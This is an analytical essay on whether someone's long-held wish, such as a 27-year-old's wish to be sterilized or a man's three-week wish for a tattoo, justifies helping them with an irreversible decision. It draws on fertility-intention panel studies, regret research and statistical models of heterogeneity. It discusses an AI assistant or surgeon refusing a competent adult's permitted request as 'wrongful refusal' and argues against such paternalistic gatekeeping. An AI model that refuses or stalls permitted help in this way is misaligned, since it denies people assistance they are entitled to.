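# When past preference stability justifies helping someone make an irreversible decision

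## The question, the terms and the argument to be tested

An irreversible decision is one that a person cannot undo, or can undo only in part and with great difficulty. Sterilization is an example, and a tattoo is a milder one. People usually need someone else to carry out the decision, such as a surgeon or a tattooist. They may also want help finding a surgeon and writing to one, and some now ask AI assistants for this. People who ask for such help often mention how long they have wanted the procedure, which seems like a good reason to help them. Whether it is one depends on what a long-held wish shows about what the person will want in future, and on whether a competent adult needs to give such evidence at all.

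Ruth, an invented patient, is 27 and tells an AI assistant that she has not wanted children since she was 15. She asks it to find a surgeon who will remove her fallopian tubes, which carry eggs from the ovaries to the womb, and to help her write the request. *Sterilisation of young, competent, and childless adults* (Benn and Lupton, 2005) describes a similar real patient, a 26-year-old manager of a large London legal practice who asked a gynecologist to sterilize her. She and her partner of five years had talked about children at length and wanted none. She distrusted other contraception, wanted to travel, thought the world had enough people in it, and had a heart defect that made pregnancy risky. The gynecologist suggested a hormonal IUD, a device that sits in the womb, and asked whether her partner would consider a vasectomy. She turned down the IUD and would not ask her partner, who was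 only 25 and might want children with someone else if she died early. Ruth has no heart defect, which makes her request harder to defend on medical grounds. Her wish for help with the wording is also realistic. In UConn Today's *Voluntary Sterilization*, a scholar of health communication describes how hard patients find it to talk to their doctors about the operation.

Owen, also invented and also 27, has wanted a tattoo on his forearm for three weeks. He asks the same assistant to find a studio and tidy up his sketch. Ruth has held her wish for twelve years, but Owen has much less to lose if he changes his mind. The assistant should be warier of helping Owen if only the length of the wish matters, and warier of helping Ruth if only the stakes matter.

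### What the terms mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y", which separates it from simply liking or wanting one thing. Anyone who gives weight to a long-held preference therefore has to ask which comparison has lasted. Ruth has preferred a life without children to a life with them since she was 15, but her preference for surgery over an IUD is a separate comparison and may be a month old. Owen may have wanted a tattoo of some kind since school, with only his choice of design being three weeks old.

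Persistence is how long a person has held a preference without a break. If Ruth spent a year at 22 hoping for a baby with a former boyfriend, her persistence is at most five years, even if she says she felt the same way at 15 as she does now. Robustness is whether the preference has survived changes of mood, partner, income, information and social pressure. A two-year preference that has survived a divorce, a pay rise and the birth of a niece can be more robust than one that has lasted twelve years because nothing tested it.

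Preferences can change in more than one way. Sometimes a preference changes because a belief does. A person who buys fluoride toothpaste because she thinks it prevents cavities may stop preferring it once she stops believing that. At other times the liking itself changes, as when someone tires of a favorite mustard without learning anything new about it. Ruth could drop her request because she learns that an IUD would give her what she wants, or because she comes to want a child. An assistant can test for the first kind of change in an afternoon by giving her good information, but it has no such test for the second.

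Irreversibility comes in degrees. A laser can fade or clear many tattoos, though treatment takes time and money, is uncomfortable, and sometimes leaves a scar. Whether sterilization can be reversed depends largely on the technique. If a surgeon has cut or clipped the tubes, another surgeon can sometimes rejoin the ends, and according to UChicago Medicine's *Female Sterilization Surgery (Tubal Ligation and Tubal Removal)*, the odds are generally better when a large portion of healthy tube remains. Surgeons cannot rejoin tubes that have been removed. In vitro fertilization (IVF) may still be possible, because a clinic fertilizes the egg outside the body and so doesn't need the tubes. Papageorgiou, Pergialiotis and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic-Assisted Tubal Reanastomosis After Sterilization in the IVF Era*, note that IVF involves high fees, repeated rounds of hormones, and a chance of success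 that depends strongly on age. Ruth's operation would therefore be fully irreversible as surgery but only partly irreversible as a decision against pregnancy. Which of these a person means by calling sterilization "permanent" affects how much caution the word can justify.

Decision regret is the later judgment that one should have chosen otherwise, which is different from sadness about how things turned out. At 45, Ruth might feel a pang at a friend's daughter's graduation and still think she chose well. She might even want her fertility back without thinking that she made a mistake at 27. Chiang, Gariepy and colleagues (2026), in *Desire for reversal after tubal sterilization in the United States, 2006–2023*, point out that a desire for reversal may reflect later changes in a woman's life, but may also reflect poor counseling, too few alternatives or pressure. A woman who never understood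 that the operation was permanent has a grievance against whoever counseled her, but her regret is weak evidence about whether someone who did understand would regret it. Predicted regret is an estimate, made by the chooser or someone else, that decision regret will follow. A surgeon who tells Ruth that she will regret her choice is predicting regret, and so is Ruth when she worries that she will.

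Competence, which many writers call capacity, is the ability to make a particular decision for oneself. Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment*, divides it into the abilities to communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate one's situation and the consequences, and reason about the options. The legal test in England and Wales is similar. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, people lack capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of failing to decide. Age alone cannot establish incapacity, so "you are only 27" does not count against Ruth.

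Doctors judge competence by how a patient reaches a decision, and a patient may competently choose something that the doctor thinks foolish. Stability plays only a small part in the assessment. Appelbaum notes that frequent reversals of choice may indicate a lack of capacity when a psychiatric or neurological condition causes them. This concern is about patients who cannot settle on an answer, and patients do not need to have wanted the same thing for years to meet it. Appelbaum also accepts a sliding scale, to which some commentators object, that makes the test stricter as the likely consequences become more serious. On that scale, Ruth has to show a firmer grasp of her decision than Owen does of his, but she need not have wanted it for longer.

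The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interference with a person against their will on the ground that they will be better off for it. Soft paternalism allows interference only to make sure that a choice is informed and voluntary, while hard paternalism allows a helper to override even an informed and voluntary choice for the chooser's own good. The entry illustrates the difference with John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge when nobody present speaks his language. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go on if he does. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. Checking that Ruth knows no surgeon can put her tubes back is the soft kind. Refusing her for her own good after she has shown that she knows this is the hard kind,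 if declining to help counts as interference at all.

### Two ways to go wrong

A helper can make two mistakes with someone like Ruth. Wrongful help is helping with a choice the person later regrets, and wrongful refusal is refusing to help with a choice the person would have endorsed for life.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, following the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, describes a related pair of errors. Treating people as able to decide when they are not leaves them unprotected, and treating them as unable when they are able takes away their control over their own lives. These errors overlap with the earlier pair but are not the same. A surgeon can be right that Ruth is competent and still help wrongfully, because competent people can also regret their decisions.

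In *Committee Opinion No. 695* (2017), the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) acknowledged that some women in the United States who wanted to stay fertile were sterilized without their knowledge or consent, while others who wanted the operation could not get it. Sterilizing women who had not asked for it is a graver wrong than wrongly helping someone who asked, but it explains why the profession built safeguards against coercion. Those safeguards also slow down women who know what they want. In its current statement, *Permanent Contraception* (2024), ACOG recognizes a right of unimpeded access and admits that it is unclear how to write policies that protect against coercion without creating barriers.

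A helper who holds back because a decision is irreversible should also ask whether the effects of holding back can be reversed. Refusing Ruth is sometimes the safer mistake, because she can ask again next year. But she can become pregnant in the meantime, and the pregnancy will end in birth, abortion or miscarriage, none of which can be undone. Even if she doesn't become pregnant, she cannot get back years of using contraception that she dislikes and worrying that it will fail. For Owen, delay usually means only a summer without his tattoo. But if he wants his dying father to see it, waiting even a month may permanently rule that out.

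### The stability argument and its rival

The thought that a long-held wish deserves help can be laid out as an argument with four premises.

1. The wish has lasted for a long time.
2. Wishes that have lasted for a long time tend to go on lasting.
3. A person who acts on a wish that goes on lasting will not regret it.
4. If regret is unlikely, concern for the person gives no reason to withhold help.

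So help is justified.

Doctors already rely on something like this stability argument. The guidance in *Opportunistic salpingectomy for ovarian cancer prevention* (2026) restricts the removal of the fallopian tubes to lower cancer risk to women who have completed their childbearing or have "a definitive desire for permanent contraception". A definitive desire need not be long-standing, but a long history is the obvious evidence to offer for it.

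The word "tend" in premise 2 makes the argument a matter of probabilities, and it is worth seeing how they combine:

P(regret) = P(wish lasts) × P(regret, if it lasts) + P(wish fades) × P(regret, if it fades)

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a wish like Ruth's has a 90% chance of lasting, that 5% of people whose wish lasts regret acting on it, and that 50% of people whose wish fades regret it. The overall chance of regret is then 4.5% plus 5%, or 9.5%, and nearly half of it comes from people whose wish lasts.

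Premise 3 is not true by definition, though it may seem close to it. Ruth could go on wanting no children and still regret the surgery because of a complication, or because a better contraceptive came along. Conversely, a person whose wish fades may look back without regret. Choices that change the person who makes them, which philosophers discuss as transformative experience, raise a deeper difficulty.

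Premise 4 is an ethical claim, and survey evidence alone could not settle it. It assumes that a caring helper would worry only about regret, although surgery carries other risks. It also does not fully support the conclusion, since a helper might have reasons to decline that have nothing to do with concern for Ruth.

The stability argument supports helping people with a long record of wanting the same thing, but it is often misused to justify refusing people without one. Owen fails premise 1, which shows only that the case for helping him needs a different argument. "He has only wanted it for three weeks" does not imply "nobody should help him" unless one adds the much stronger claim that help is justified only when a wish is stable.

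The rival view rejects that stronger claim and holds that a competent, informed and voluntary choice made now is enough, whether or not the preference has been stable. Owen qualifies this afternoon if he is sober and knows what a tattoo is. Ruth also qualifies, and would even if she had made up her mind only last Tuesday. Many people will think that too quick in Ruth's case. A defender of the rival view can soften this result by treating a sudden wish as a reason to check for pressure, panic or misunderstanding, which is only soft paternalism. Stability then counts as evidence that the choice is voluntary, but a helper who has better evidence does not need it.

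The two views agree that the assistant should help Ruth as described. They disagree about a version of Ruth who decided last Tuesday, and about someone who has wanted an operation for twenty years because of a delusion and so is not competent to choose it. A surgeon who turns Ruth away in the original case has to reject both views, and so owes her an explanation of which premise is false and why her competent choice is not enough.

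Premise 1 is tested in the sections on whether past wishes have authority over present ones and on what an AI assistant can know about a user. Premise 2 is tested in the sections on how often long-held wishes change and on what a long record shows. Premise 3 is tested in the sections on how often people regret sterilization and tattoos and on choices that change the person who makes them. Premise 4 is tested in the sections on what people lose by waiting or being refused and on whether predicted regret is a reason against a choice. The final step to "help is justified" and the rival view are tested in the sections on when a helper may hold back and on how much help an AI assistant should give.

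## How often long-held wishes change

Premise 2 of the stability argument is that long-held wishes tend to last. The best test is a panel study, in which researchers ask the same people the same questions years apart. Most of the available panels are about having children, so they are much more relevant to Ruth than to Owen. They also tend to record what people wanted at the first interview but not how long they had wanted it. The rates of change below therefore describe people with a wish like Ruth's, however long they had held it. Ruth has held hers for twelve years, so she may be among the steadier of them.

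### Intending no child, then and three years later

Albertini and Brini (2021), in *I've changed my mind*, used survey data from people in nine countries, including France and Russia, who were interviewed twice, three years apart. They studied childless women aged 20 to 45 and childless men aged 20 to 50 who said they were physically able to have children. At the first interview, 2,533 of them did not intend to have a child in the next three years. By the second, 238 (9%) had become parents, 1,333 (53%) still did not intend to have a child in the next three years, and 962 (38%) now intended to.

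The question covered only the next three years, so the answers don't show that nearly half of those who wanted no children dropped the wish, which would put premise 2 in serious trouble. About half of these people were under 25 and a quarter were students. A student who answers no at 22 and yes at 25 may have planned all along to have a child at 27. Albertini and Brini therefore call the 962 "postponers". The survey also asked whether people intended to have any children at all, which is much closer to the question Ruth has answered for herself, but Albertini and Brini set those answers aside because short-term intentions predict behavior better. Even the 238 births are an imperfect sign of changed minds, since some of the pregnancies were presumably accidents.

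Age made a large difference. The study's published age breakdown allows a rough calculation of how many people switched, among the 2,295 who still had no child at the second interview:

| Age at first interview | Share who now intended a child within three years |
|---|---|
| 20–24 | 44% |
| 25–29 | 60% |
| 30–34 | 45% |
| 35–39 | 31% |
| 40 and over | 10% |

Ruth is 27, which puts her in the group with the highest rate. But 60% is far too high as an estimate of her chance of changing her mind, because many people who always meant to have children start to think the time has come at that age. The 10% at the bottom of the table is also hard to interpret. A woman of 43 may not intend to have a child because she thinks she has left it too late, even if she would like one.

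New partners mattered too. On the same kind of calculation, 59% of those who had found a partner between the interviews now intended to have a child, compared with 39% of those who had stayed single, 42% of those who had stayed with the same partner, and 22% of those whose relationship had ended without a new one beginning. Robustness therefore deserves attention alongside persistence, because someone who has wanted no children through ten single years doesn't yet know whether they would feel the same after meeting a partner who wants children.

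The reasons people gave at the first interview were less useful for predicting who would switch. The survey asked how much worse a child would make their freedom, job prospects and finances. Albertini and Brini report that such attitudes are linked to keeping the intention, but the averages were close. On an index from 0 to 5, people who kept intending no child had scored 3.21, and the postponers 3.14. A well-argued case against having children, like one Ruth might make in her letter to a surgeon, may therefore be weaker evidence of a lasting wish than it seems.

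Albertini and Brini had expected people who intend no child to change their minds less often than people who intend one, because going against a social norm takes some conviction. They found this only among people aged 40 and over, and the opposite was true below 35. Of the 1,830 people who had wanted a child within three years and still had none, 28% no longer wanted one in that time, while 42% of those who had intended no child and still had none now intended to have one. Part of the difference comes from the question's three-year limit, because people outgrow the answer "not in the next three years", whereas someone who wants a child soon can keep giving the same answer until they have one.

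Many of the answers were also tentative from the start. Respondents could choose "definitely not", "probably not", "probably yes" or "definitely yes", and moving between the two middle answers is a much smaller change than moving between the outer ones. *Uncertainty and flexibility of fertility intentions*, which draws on the same family of surveys in five countries, counts both "probably" answers as uncertain. Four in ten respondents gave one of these answers, whether the question was about the next few years or about having children at all. Jones notes in *Are Uncertain Fertility Intentions a Temporary or Long-term Outlook?* that research also points to a substantial minority of women in the United States who don't know what they intend.

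People's certainty about a plan helps predict whether they carry it out. The Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health, summarizes a US panel study of white adults aged 16 to 39, 37% of whom had a child between two interviews. Among those who had been very sure they would have a child, 61% did. The share was steadily lower among people with weaker intentions, and lower still among those who intended not to have one. A helper who wants to know whether Ruth's wish will last should therefore ask how certain she is as well as how long she has felt that way.

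### Expecting never to have children

Studies that follow people for decades come closer to Ruth's case. In *Childless Expectations and Childlessness over the Life Course*, Rybinska and Morgan (2019) used nineteen rounds of interviews with American women who were in their teens or early twenties in 1979. A quarter of the women said at some point that they expected to have no children. Of all the women, 14.8% remained childless, and more than one in ten became mothers after considering childlessness.

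Dividing one figure by the other suggests that at least two in five of the women who ever expected to have no children later had a child. But this group includes women who gave that answer only once, perhaps at 19, as well as those who gave it at every interview. Expecting no children is also different from wanting none, since a woman may expect none because she has no partner or cannot conceive.

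Rybinska and Morgan nevertheless found that women's expectation of childlessness strongly predicted lifelong childlessness, whatever age they reported it. This is consistent with many of them changing their minds. If somewhat under 60% of the women who ever expected childlessness remained childless, that is about four times the rate among women in general, even though over 40% of them became mothers. Premise 2 requires only the tendency, but a helper who wants to know how safe it is to rely on Ruth's wish also needs to know the rate.

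The overall chance of regret depends heavily on that rate. The formula in the previous section used an invented 90% chance that Ruth's wish will last and gave a 9.5% chance of regret. With a 60% chance that it will last, and the same invented rates of regret, the result rises to 23%. The true chance that Ruth's wish will last is probably well above 60%, because she has wanted the same thing for twelve years rather than saying so only once, but these studies do not show how far above.

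Rybinska and Morgan also found that women most often came to be childless by repeatedly putting off children until they no longer expected any, or by going back and forth over the years, rather than by steadily refusing to have them. Gemmill (2018), in *From Some to None?*, grouped the permanently childless women in the same survey by how their expectations had developed. In her analysis, 56% belonged to a group that expected childlessness before age 30, and 44% came to expect it later.

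Gemmill started with women who had ended up childless and looked back at what they used to expect, so the 56% doesn't support Ruth's case. Ruth's surgeon wants to know what happens later to women who expect childlessness at 27. Gemmill's group by design excludes women who expected it at 27 and had a baby at 35.

People also stop wanting children. Heaton, Jacobson and Holland (1999), in *Persistence and change in decisions to remain childless*, followed Americans aged 19 to 39 who had no children when the study began. More people switched from wanting children to not wanting them than wanted none both times, and only a relatively small group intended no child and then had one. *Using panel data to examine pregnancy attitudes over time* (2015) reports that almost one in five of 1,440 people in the same study changed their intentions over six years. It also describes a later analysis of people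 who had wanted a child, or another child, of whom 15% no longer intended one at the second interview and 6% had become unsure. Few doctors warn couples trying for a baby that they may stop wanting one, though that would be as fair as warning Ruth that she may come to want children.

Ray, Harcey and colleagues measured a smaller kind of change in *Stability and change in personal fertility ideals among U.S. women*. They asked 879 women how many children they would ideally have, and asked again three years later. The number was the same for 69%, and the rest were split about evenly between raising and lowering it. A woman who went from two to three counts as having changed, so the study tells us little about how often women whose ideal was zero later raised it. It also covers only women who stayed with the same man through both interviews, which leaves out the new partnerships that accompanied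 so much switching in Europe.

In a British panel that Population Europe summarizes, people under 30 were much more likely than older people to revise the number of children they wanted over five or six years. Hedrih (2026), in *Big five personality traits predict fertility expectations across reproductive age*, reported on a Dutch study that grouped people by how their expectations developed. It placed 44% of men and 40% of women in a group who steadily expected to become parents until well into their thirties. So fewer than half of the people studied held even this conventional expectation steadily.

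Measured stability also depends on how often researchers ask. *Using panel data to examine pregnancy attitudes over time* describes a Michigan project that surveyed about a thousand women every week for two and a half years, starting when they were 18 or 19. In any given week, nine in ten were strongly motivated to avoid pregnancy, but only seven in ten remained so throughout. A study with two interviews would have missed anyone who wavered between them and then changed back. Nobody questioned Ruth every week between 15 and 27, so she may have had doubts that she has forgotten. That may not matter much, because a passing doubt at 19 is a poor reason to distrust a settled wish at 27.

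Most of these findings come from people who were young when a childless life was a less common plan. According to Michigan State University's *MSU study finds number of US nonparents who never want children* (2025), the share of American nonparents who never want children rose from 14% in 2002 to 29% in 2023. Each round of the survey sampled different people, so the rise does not show that individuals changed their minds. But it makes the older rates of change harder to apply to Ruth. She may face less pressure to give up her wish than a woman of 27 did in 1988, or the larger group may include more people who are less committed to it. Researchers will have to follow today's twenty-somethings for another fifteen years or so to find out.

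### What childfree adults remember

A different kind of survey seems to give Ruth much stronger support. For *Prevalence, age of decision, and interpersonal warmth judgements of childfree adults*, Neal and Neal (2022) surveyed 1,500 adults in Michigan and counted people as childfree if they had no children, planned none and did not wish they had any. About 34% of the childfree group said they had decided not to have children in their teens, and 32% in their twenties. Neal and Neal (2023) surveyed another 1,000 adults for a replication under the same title and got almost the same result, with 33% in their teens and 34% in their twenties. In the 2022 paper, they conclude that doctors who hesitate to sterilize childfree women for fear that the women will change their minds are "misinformed and paternalistic".

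The survey could identify early deciders only if their decision had lasted. Suppose two classmates both decide at 15 that they want no children. One is childfree at 45 and tells the Neals that she decided in her teens. The other had a son at 31, so the Neals count her as a parent and never ask whether she once decided against having children. If every early decider who changed her mind is left out of the group in this way, early decisions will look firm no matter how many were reversed. Neal and Neal acknowledge this survivorship bias in both papers.

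In the replication, Neal and Neal reply that if early deciders often changed their minds, the ones who remain should be mostly young, because the older ones would have become parents. But people who said they had decided in their teens were 45 on average. They conclude that changing one's mind is not the dominant path.

The survey's average age of 45 could occur even if half of all teenage deciders had changed their minds. Suppose that at every age from 20 to 69 there are a hundred people who decided in their teens to have no children. If none of them ever changes their mind, their average age is 44.5. If half of them become parents on turning 30, the average age of those who remain childfree falls only to about 41, because half of the people in the four older decades are still counted. The survey's figure has a standard error of about two and a half years, so it is reasonably consistent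 with both cases.

The recalled ages have other weaknesses. As Neal and Neal point out, a childfree 25-year-old can only report having decided early, which raises the share of early decisions. People may also report deciding earlier than they did. In the 2022 survey, a quarter of the childfree respondents gave no usable answer to the question. But the surveys do show that many people who say they decided young are still childfree in middle age. This is enough to refute the claim that Ruth is bound to change her mind, but it doesn't show how likely she is to do so.

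Neal and Neal also asked people over 70 whether they agreed that they would change almost nothing if they could live their lives again. Parents expressed slightly more regret than childfree people, but the difference was not statistically significant. The university's press release, *MSU study confirms* (Ward, 2023), reported this result under a headline saying that people who don't want children "don't regret it later". But the question did not mention children, and anyone who came to regret not wanting children and had a child in time would have been counted as a parent.

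### How well people predict their own change

A helper could also ask Ruth whether she thinks she will change her mind. She will probably say no. In the best-known study of how far to trust such forecasts, *The end of history illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed over the past decade, or would change over the next one. People of all ages believed they had changed a lot and would change relatively little from then on.

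The study compared forecasts with memories. If 30-year-olds predict little change by 40, and 40-year-olds remember a lot of change since 30, at least one group seems to be wrong. In one experiment, some participants said how much they would pay to see their current favorite band in ten years, and others said how much they would pay to see their favorite band from ten years ago now. The first group would pay 61% more. Owen's situation is similar, because he is about to pay for something he likes at 27 and will still be looking at when he is 37.

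Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the gap between predicted and reported change might come from bad memories rather than bad forecasts, since people may exaggerate how much they have changed. He also doubted the concert experiment, because fans of a former favorite band know about its disappointing later albums, while fans of a current favorite can still hope for good ones. Finally, he argued that a person may be sure she will become more or less outgoing without knowing which. Her best single guess is then that she will stay the same, even though she expects to change.

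That last point is a good one about personality, but it is weaker for Ruth. She already wants no children, so her wish can change only toward wanting some. When she predicts that it will stay the same, she isn't choosing a midpoint between possible changes in opposite directions.

To avoid relying on memory, researchers need to record people's forecasts and then wait. The Midlife in the United States survey (MIDUS) did this for life satisfaction, which people rated from 0 to 10 at interviews about a decade apart. Harris and Busseri (2019) analyzed the survey and concluded that most people had either predicted their future satisfaction correctly or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson drew the opposite conclusion from the same survey in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (2020). They objected that Harris and Busseri had looked at averages, which can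 hide individual changes, just as the average height of a skyscraper's elevators can stay steady while every elevator is moving up or down.

Busseri and Harris replied in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (2020) that they had looked at individuals too. When they ignored whether people moved up or down, 36% had expected too little change, 38% had been accurate and 26% had expected too much. They also confirmed that people had changed by 0.97 points on average after predicting 0.82. Both sides can therefore be right, because people underestimated change on average, but by about a seventh of a point on an eleven-point scale, and most individuals did not underestimate it at all. As Quoidbach and colleagues say, individual change is what counts, since a steady national average would not help Ruth if her own wish had changed. But an error this small gives little reason to dismiss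 what she says about her future.

Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, measured all three kinds of change in the same people. They followed 155 college students for a year and 203 students for the four months around their graduation. The students rated their own personalities and values, predicted their later ratings, and at the end tried to recall their earlier ones.

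The students predicted much less change than they went through, by 0.72 standard deviations on average. They also remembered less change than had occurred, by 0.51. This answers Jarrett's worry about memory, at least for these students, because comparing forecasts with memories that understate change makes the illusion look smaller than it is.

Most of the error came from students failing to foresee that their personality ratings would fall. In the year-long study, students whose ratings fell had predicted a rise of nearly 4 points out of 100 but dropped by about 12. Those whose ratings rose had predicted a gain of 8 points and gained 13. People seem to find it easier to imagine improving than becoming someone they would now consider worse. If Ruth thinks of wanting a baby as giving in to pressure, she may find it particularly hard to imagine wanting one.

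However, 0.72 may be too high. A student who answers a little carelessly will give different ratings a year apart even if she hasn't changed, and the study counts the difference as actual change. Carelessness affects her prediction less, because she makes it in the same sitting as her current rating and can adjust one to get the other. The same is true of her memory at the end. Random error in the answers would therefore make people seem to underestimate both future and past change, which is the pattern Molouki and colleagues found. They report that a ten-item personality test did not fit this pattern. When they gave their tests to another group twice in two weeks, that test produced much more consistent answers than the five-item one. One exception doesn't prove that carelessness explains the other results, but it suggests that some of the apparent unforeseen change was random error.

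None of these studies asked people to predict whether they would want children. Molouki and colleagues deliberately left out preferences because they wanted to measure whether people got better or worse, and a change in preference is usually neither. But they connect their work to projection bias, a term from a 2003 paper by the economists Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin for the tendency to overestimate how much one's future preferences will resemble one's present ones. For example, a hungry shopper buys too much food because she shops for her current appetite, even though she knows she will have eaten by tomorrow.

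Projection bias can be partial. Suppose Ruth rates the appeal of having a child at 1 out of 10 today and, unknown to her, will rate it at 7 when she is 36. With no bias she would predict 7, and with complete bias she would predict 1. If she is halfway between, she predicts 4, and honestly reports that she may soften a little but will never want a child. Someone whose rating will stay at 1 predicts correctly with or without the bias, so a helper cannot tell from a confident forecast whether the person's rating will change. When Ruth says she will never want children, she is partly repeating to the assistant that she doesn't want them now, so her forecast should add only a little weight to her twelve-year record.

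## What a long record of wanting something shows

If Ruth's forecast adds only a little, a helper has to rely mainly on her twelve-year record. A wish may grow firmer the longer someone holds it, but a long record would be good evidence even if it didn't. Some people who want no children at 15 change their minds easily, and others hardly ever do. By 27, most of those who change their minds easily have already done so. Someone who still wants no children at that age therefore probably seldom changes her mind about it, even if her wish is no firmer than when she formed it.

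### A group with two types of people

Suppose 1,000 people form the same wish on the same day. Half are settled, and 1% of them change their minds each year. The other half are unsettled, and 20% of them do. Both rates are invented and constant over time.

| Years held | Settled people left | Unsettled people left | Total | Chance of holding the wish ten more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 51% |
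| 5 | 475 | 164 | 639 | 70% |
| 10 | 452 | 54 | 506 | 82% |
| 15 | 430 | 18 | 448 | 87% |
| 20 | 409 | 6 | 415 | 89% |

Each percentage is the share of people holding the wish who still hold it ten years later. For example, of the 506 people who have held the wish for ten years, 415 (82%) still hold it after twenty.

More generally, let s be the share of people who are settled at the start, and let a and b be the yearly rates at which settled and unsettled people change their minds. The share of the group that still holds the wish after t years is:

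S(t) = s × (1 − a)^t + (1 − s) × (1 − b)^t

The chance that someone who has held the wish for t years will hold it for n more is S(t + n) / S(t). Ruth has held hers for twelve years, so the invented rates give an 85% chance that she will hold it for ten more.

In the first year, 105 of the 1,000 people change their minds, or 10.5%. In the eleventh year, about 15 of the remaining 506 do, or 3%. An observer who saw only the totals might conclude that people's wishes had become more than three times as firm, although no one's had. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes many such illusions. For example, former prisoners return to crime at a lower rate the longer they have been free. A mixture of "reformed" and "incorrigible" people would produce the same decline even if each person's likelihood of reoffending stayed constant. Statisticians call such hidden differences between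 people unobserved heterogeneity.

How much a long record is worth depends on the rates, as other invented figures show:

| Assumption | Chance of ten more years, at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half settled, rates of 1% and 20% | 51% | 70% | 82% |
| One in ten settled, rates of 1% and 20% | 19% | 30% | 49% |
| Half settled, rates of 3% and 20% | 42% | 56% | 66% |
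| Half settled, rates of 1% and 5% | 75% | 77% | 78% |
| Everyone alike, rate of 6.6% | 51% | 51% | 51% |

If settled people are rare, someone who has wanted the same thing for ten years is still only about as likely to be settled as not. If unsettled people change their minds only a little faster than settled ones, a ten-year record raises the probability that someone is settled by just three percentage points. A helper who says "twelve years, so she must be sure" is assuming both that many people are settled and that the rest would have changed their minds by now.

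People differ by degrees in how readily they change their minds. Hill and Kriesi, in *Classification by Opinion-Changing Behavior*, analyzed a survey that asked Swiss citizens four times in about two years what they thought of six policies to cut pollution from cars. Depending on the policy, they estimated that 37–58% of people stayed on one side, 39–58% wavered at random, and only 2–8% made one lasting switch. The same person could be firm about speed limits and waver about a fuel tax. A helper therefore needs to know whether Ruth is settled about children, not just whether she is generally steady. Her general steadiness is still some evidence. The Migration Policy Centre describes ten years of British surveys in which people who were open-minded or comfortable with uncertainty changed their political views more than others did.

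Özoruç, Vermunt and colleagues (2025) found similar differences in whether people expect to have children in *Big Five Personality Traits and Trajectories of Fertility Expectations*, the Dutch study in which fewer than half of the participants steadily expected to become parents. One group, 8% of the men, mostly answered "no" from their twenties onward. Another 12% went back and forth between "no" and "I don't know" from their mid-twenties. The researchers estimated that 6% of the first group and 54% of the second became fathers. If a man from one of these groups said at 27 that he expected no children, that one answer wouldn't reveal which group he was in.

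Part of this gap comes from the method, because the researchers sorted people into groups by births as well as answers. A man who said "no" for years and then had a child was less likely to be placed in the childfree group. A third of the participants also answered only once, so the researchers pieced the paths together from short stretches of many people's lives. Hesitation also doesn't always lead to an answer. According to *Societal pessimism and trajectories of fertility expectations among Dutch non-parents*, about one in five people were consistently unsure from an early age.

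### Whether the wish itself hardens

A wish can also harden, meaning that each person becomes less likely to drop it the longer they hold it. Ruth may have told her friends, chosen partners who agree with her and planned her finances around a life without children, all of which would make changing her mind more awkward. If the 1,000 people were all alike and their yearly chance of changing their minds fell from 10.5% to 3% over ten years, the totals could be exactly the same. So we can't tell from the totals alone whether wishes harden or the people who change easily drop out. If we have only Ruth's record, our prediction of what she will want is the same either way.

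Whether wishes grow firmer with time matters when a helper is deciding what to do about someone with a short record. If they do, making her wait a year makes her wish firmer. If they don't, she is just as likely to change her mind after the wait, and the helper has only learned a little more about her. The helper might have learned as much in an afternoon by asking how she responded to a partner who wanted children.

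Economists face the same puzzle with unemployment. The longer people have been out of work, the less likely they are to find a job in the next month. Long unemployment may damage their chances, or the most employable people may have found jobs first. In *True and Spurious Duration Dependence*, Elbers and Ridder (1982) showed that, contrary to an earlier argument, a standard kind of statistical model can separate these effects if researchers also observe something that affects people's chances. *Estimating Duration Dependence in Job Search* (2025) uses simulated jobseekers to show that ignoring the differences between people gives the wrong answer.

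Bhagia (2023), in *Duration Dependence and Heterogeneity*, separated the effects by comparing American workers who had more than two months' notice of a layoff with similar workers who had one to two months. In the first twelve weeks, the workers with longer notice left unemployment at a rate 7 percentage points higher, mostly because more of them went straight into a new job. After that, they left at a lower rate than the others. If all the workers had been alike, the early departures would not have affected the later rate, so the lower rate suggests that the most employable had already left. Bhagia estimates that their departure explains a quarter of the decline in job-finding over the first five months, and most of the decline over 48 weeks. Both effects can therefore contribute, in proportions that change over time.

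Researchers could study wishes in the same way, by comparing people who faced strong pressure to have children early in life with people who faced it later. If those who resisted the early pressure changed their minds less often afterward, that would suggest the pressure had removed the unsettled people from the group. But it might also have strengthened the wishes of those who resisted it. Bhagia had to assume that longer notice had no such lasting effect on workers. That assumption is more plausible for a layoff notice than for years of arguments with one's parents.

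### Evidence that is better than length

If a long record is valuable mainly because it separates settled people from unsettled ones, other facts can help separate them too. A fact is stronger evidence that someone is settled the more common it is among settled people compared with unsettled ones. At the invented rates, 90% of settled people and 11% of unsettled people keep a wish for ten years, so a ten-year record is about eight times as common among settled people. A five-year record is about three times as common.

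A long record is weakest as evidence when it rests only on memory. The students whom Molouki and colleagues followed remembered less change than they had gone through, and a person who has wanted an operation for two years may sincerely say ten. Suppose that this is true of one in five people who claim a ten-year record. The average chance that someone making that claim will keep the wish for ten more years would then fall only from 82% to 77%. A diary entry or a doctor's note from the time is better evidence, though it only shows what the person wanted on that date.

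Consistency with other choices is also fairly weak support. Ruth may rent a one-bedroom apartment and have a job that keeps her traveling, but the same is true of many 27-year-olds who want children later. An inconsistent choice can be more informative, so if she has paid to freeze her eggs, a helper should ask why.

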